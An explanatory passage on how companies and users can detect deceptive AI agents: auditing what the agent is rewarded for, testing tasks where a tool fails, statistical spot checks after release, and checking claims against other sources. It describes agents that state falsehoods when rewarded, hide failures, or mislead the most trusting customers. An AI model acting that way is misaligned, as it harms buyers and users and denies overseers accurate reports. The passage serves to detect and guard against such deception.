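A company that deploys an agent should first find out what behavior the agent is rewarded for. If a false statement can score higher than a true one, the company can check every claim during training and penalize the false ones. It should also test the agent on tasks where the honest answer is disappointing, for instance because a tool has been disabled or a file removed, and compare the results with those from the same tasks when nothing goes wrong.

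Developers can delay or cancel a release because of test results, whatever the agent intended. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests reportedly showed more deception than in its predecessor, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

Audits need to continue after release. If the shop retests 300 randomly chosen laptops that its agent called good and all of them pass, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such laptops are bad, which puts q below about 0.015. It should repeat this test after each update and check different groups of customers separately, in case the agent misleads only the most trusting. Some audits should cover complete descriptions, including what they leave out, and use a method that was not used in training. The shop also has to act on what it finds, not least because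 knowing about false descriptions can increase its legal liability.

Users can't inspect an agent's reward, but they can seek evidence from sources other than the agent. Someone buying a laptop through an agent can ask for the original test report, a right of return, or an opinion from someone who earns nothing from the sale. When an agent carries out a task, the user can open the file, check the booking with the airline, or read the tool's own log. Telling the agent not to guess and to report anything that went wrong also helps, but such instructions didn't reveal every failure in Guo and colleagues' tests, so a user who depends on the result should still check it.
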